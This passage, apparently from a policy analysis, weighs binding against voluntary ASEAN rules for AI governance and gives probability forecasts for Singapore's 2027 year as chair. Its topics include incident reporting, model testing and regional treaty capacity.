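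Public optimism about AI means that politicians face little pressure to slow it down, which is another reason to expect halting commitments to fail. Optimists can still want safeguards, such as testing by the companies that make chatbots. Public anger has so far followed visible harms such as online scams and sexualised deepfakes, so a reporting scheme that covered those harms would be easier to explain to voters than a threshold for biological weapons.

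### Binding rules or voluntary ones?

Supporters of binding regional rules can point to the weak results of the ASEAN Guide, which few organisations have visibly acted on. A common rule would also prevent some of the bargaining in which companies play countries with different terms against one another. The digital economy agreement shows that ASEAN can write binding law when its members expect to gain. Outside powers won't necessarily protect the region. In *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own*, Phar and Li (2026) argue that a hotline between Washington and Beijing may manage crises between the two powers but will not spare Southeast Asia the collateral damage.

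The first argument for keeping commitments voluntary is capacity, since a country without inspectors could not enforce a duty to inspect models. Negotiating the digital economy agreement took from September 2023 to May 2026, and an AI treaty that took as long might regulate models no longer in use. The need for consensus would also pull the text towards what the most reluctant member could accept, and a weak treaty is harder to replace than a voluntary guide with the same flaws.

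Some governments might use binding AI rules against their critics. Vietnam's law forbids AI content that could seriously endanger social order. If a regional treaty used similar wording, governments could cite it to make censorship seem legitimate.

The disagreement is largely about whether foreign developers respond to non-binding requests. The little evidence available suggests that they respond better to consequences. xAI acted after governments blocked its product, and banks in Singapore take guidance seriously because inspectors visit them. This favours narrow binding rules. A duty on developers to report serious incidents to national authorities would be easy to obey and need few officials to run, and willing members could introduce it without the others. Binding thresholds for the whole region would be premature while nobody there can check whether a model has reached one.

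ASEAN may not adopt even the narrow duty. Lisa Wong reports that Satvinder Singh, ASEAN's deputy secretary-general, said the approach behind the digital agreement was to make national rules work together rather than make them uniform. For AI, that would probably mean shared definitions and forms, with each government deciding what to enforce.

### Predictions for Singapore's year as chair

Singapore wants to bring the region's approaches to AI governance closer together in 2027, but none of its published plans as chair requires a frontier commitment. Teo has warned against defining "AI sovereignty" narrowly, as each country owning its chips, models and data. She wants it to mean that countries can govern AI and choose their own partners, Baharudin reports. If Singapore's neighbours accept that definition, testing foreign models would count as exercising sovereignty and be much easier to win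 support for.

The probabilities below are rough judgements. Each prediction runs to 31 December 2027 unless it gives another date.

| Prediction | Probability | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The digital economy agreement is in force for at least some members by 30 June 2027 | 80% | It is in force for nobody on that date |
| ASEAN's leaders or digital ministers adopt a text on voluntary sharing of AI incidents | 65% | No such text, or one that makes reporting compulsory |
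| At least one other ASEAN government publicly joins Singapore's incident-reporting pilot | 60% | Singapore is the only member taking part, or the pilot never starts |
| ASEAN publishes guidance on what buyers should ask AI developers about safety tests | 55% | No guidance, or guidance that does not mention the developer's tests |
| ASEAN AI SAFE publishes no test results for a foreign frontier model in three or more of the region's languages | 70% | It publishes such results |
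| No member makes the security of model weights a condition of a data centre permit | 85% | One member does so in a published rule |
| No ASEAN text names a dangerous capability and says what a developer must do when a model reaches it | 90% | A text adopted by ministers or leaders does both |
| No ASEAN text asks developers to halt development when they cannot control a risk | 95% | A text adopted by ministers or leaders asks for this |

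If the incident text is a few months late, the forecast was just too optimistic about timing. The forecast would fail more seriously if ASEAN adopted a threshold that carries a duty while incident reporting made no progress, or if a call to halt development gained wide support without any local norm behind it. Either outcome would mean that the ranking of commitments based on Acharya's conditions was wrong.

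Localization and self-interest both predict a voluntary text on incident reporting, so its adoption would not show which of them explains the result. The reports that members themselves submit would be better evidence. If governments report embarrassing failures in their own ministries, with no donor paying for the work, self-interest alone would not easily explain it.
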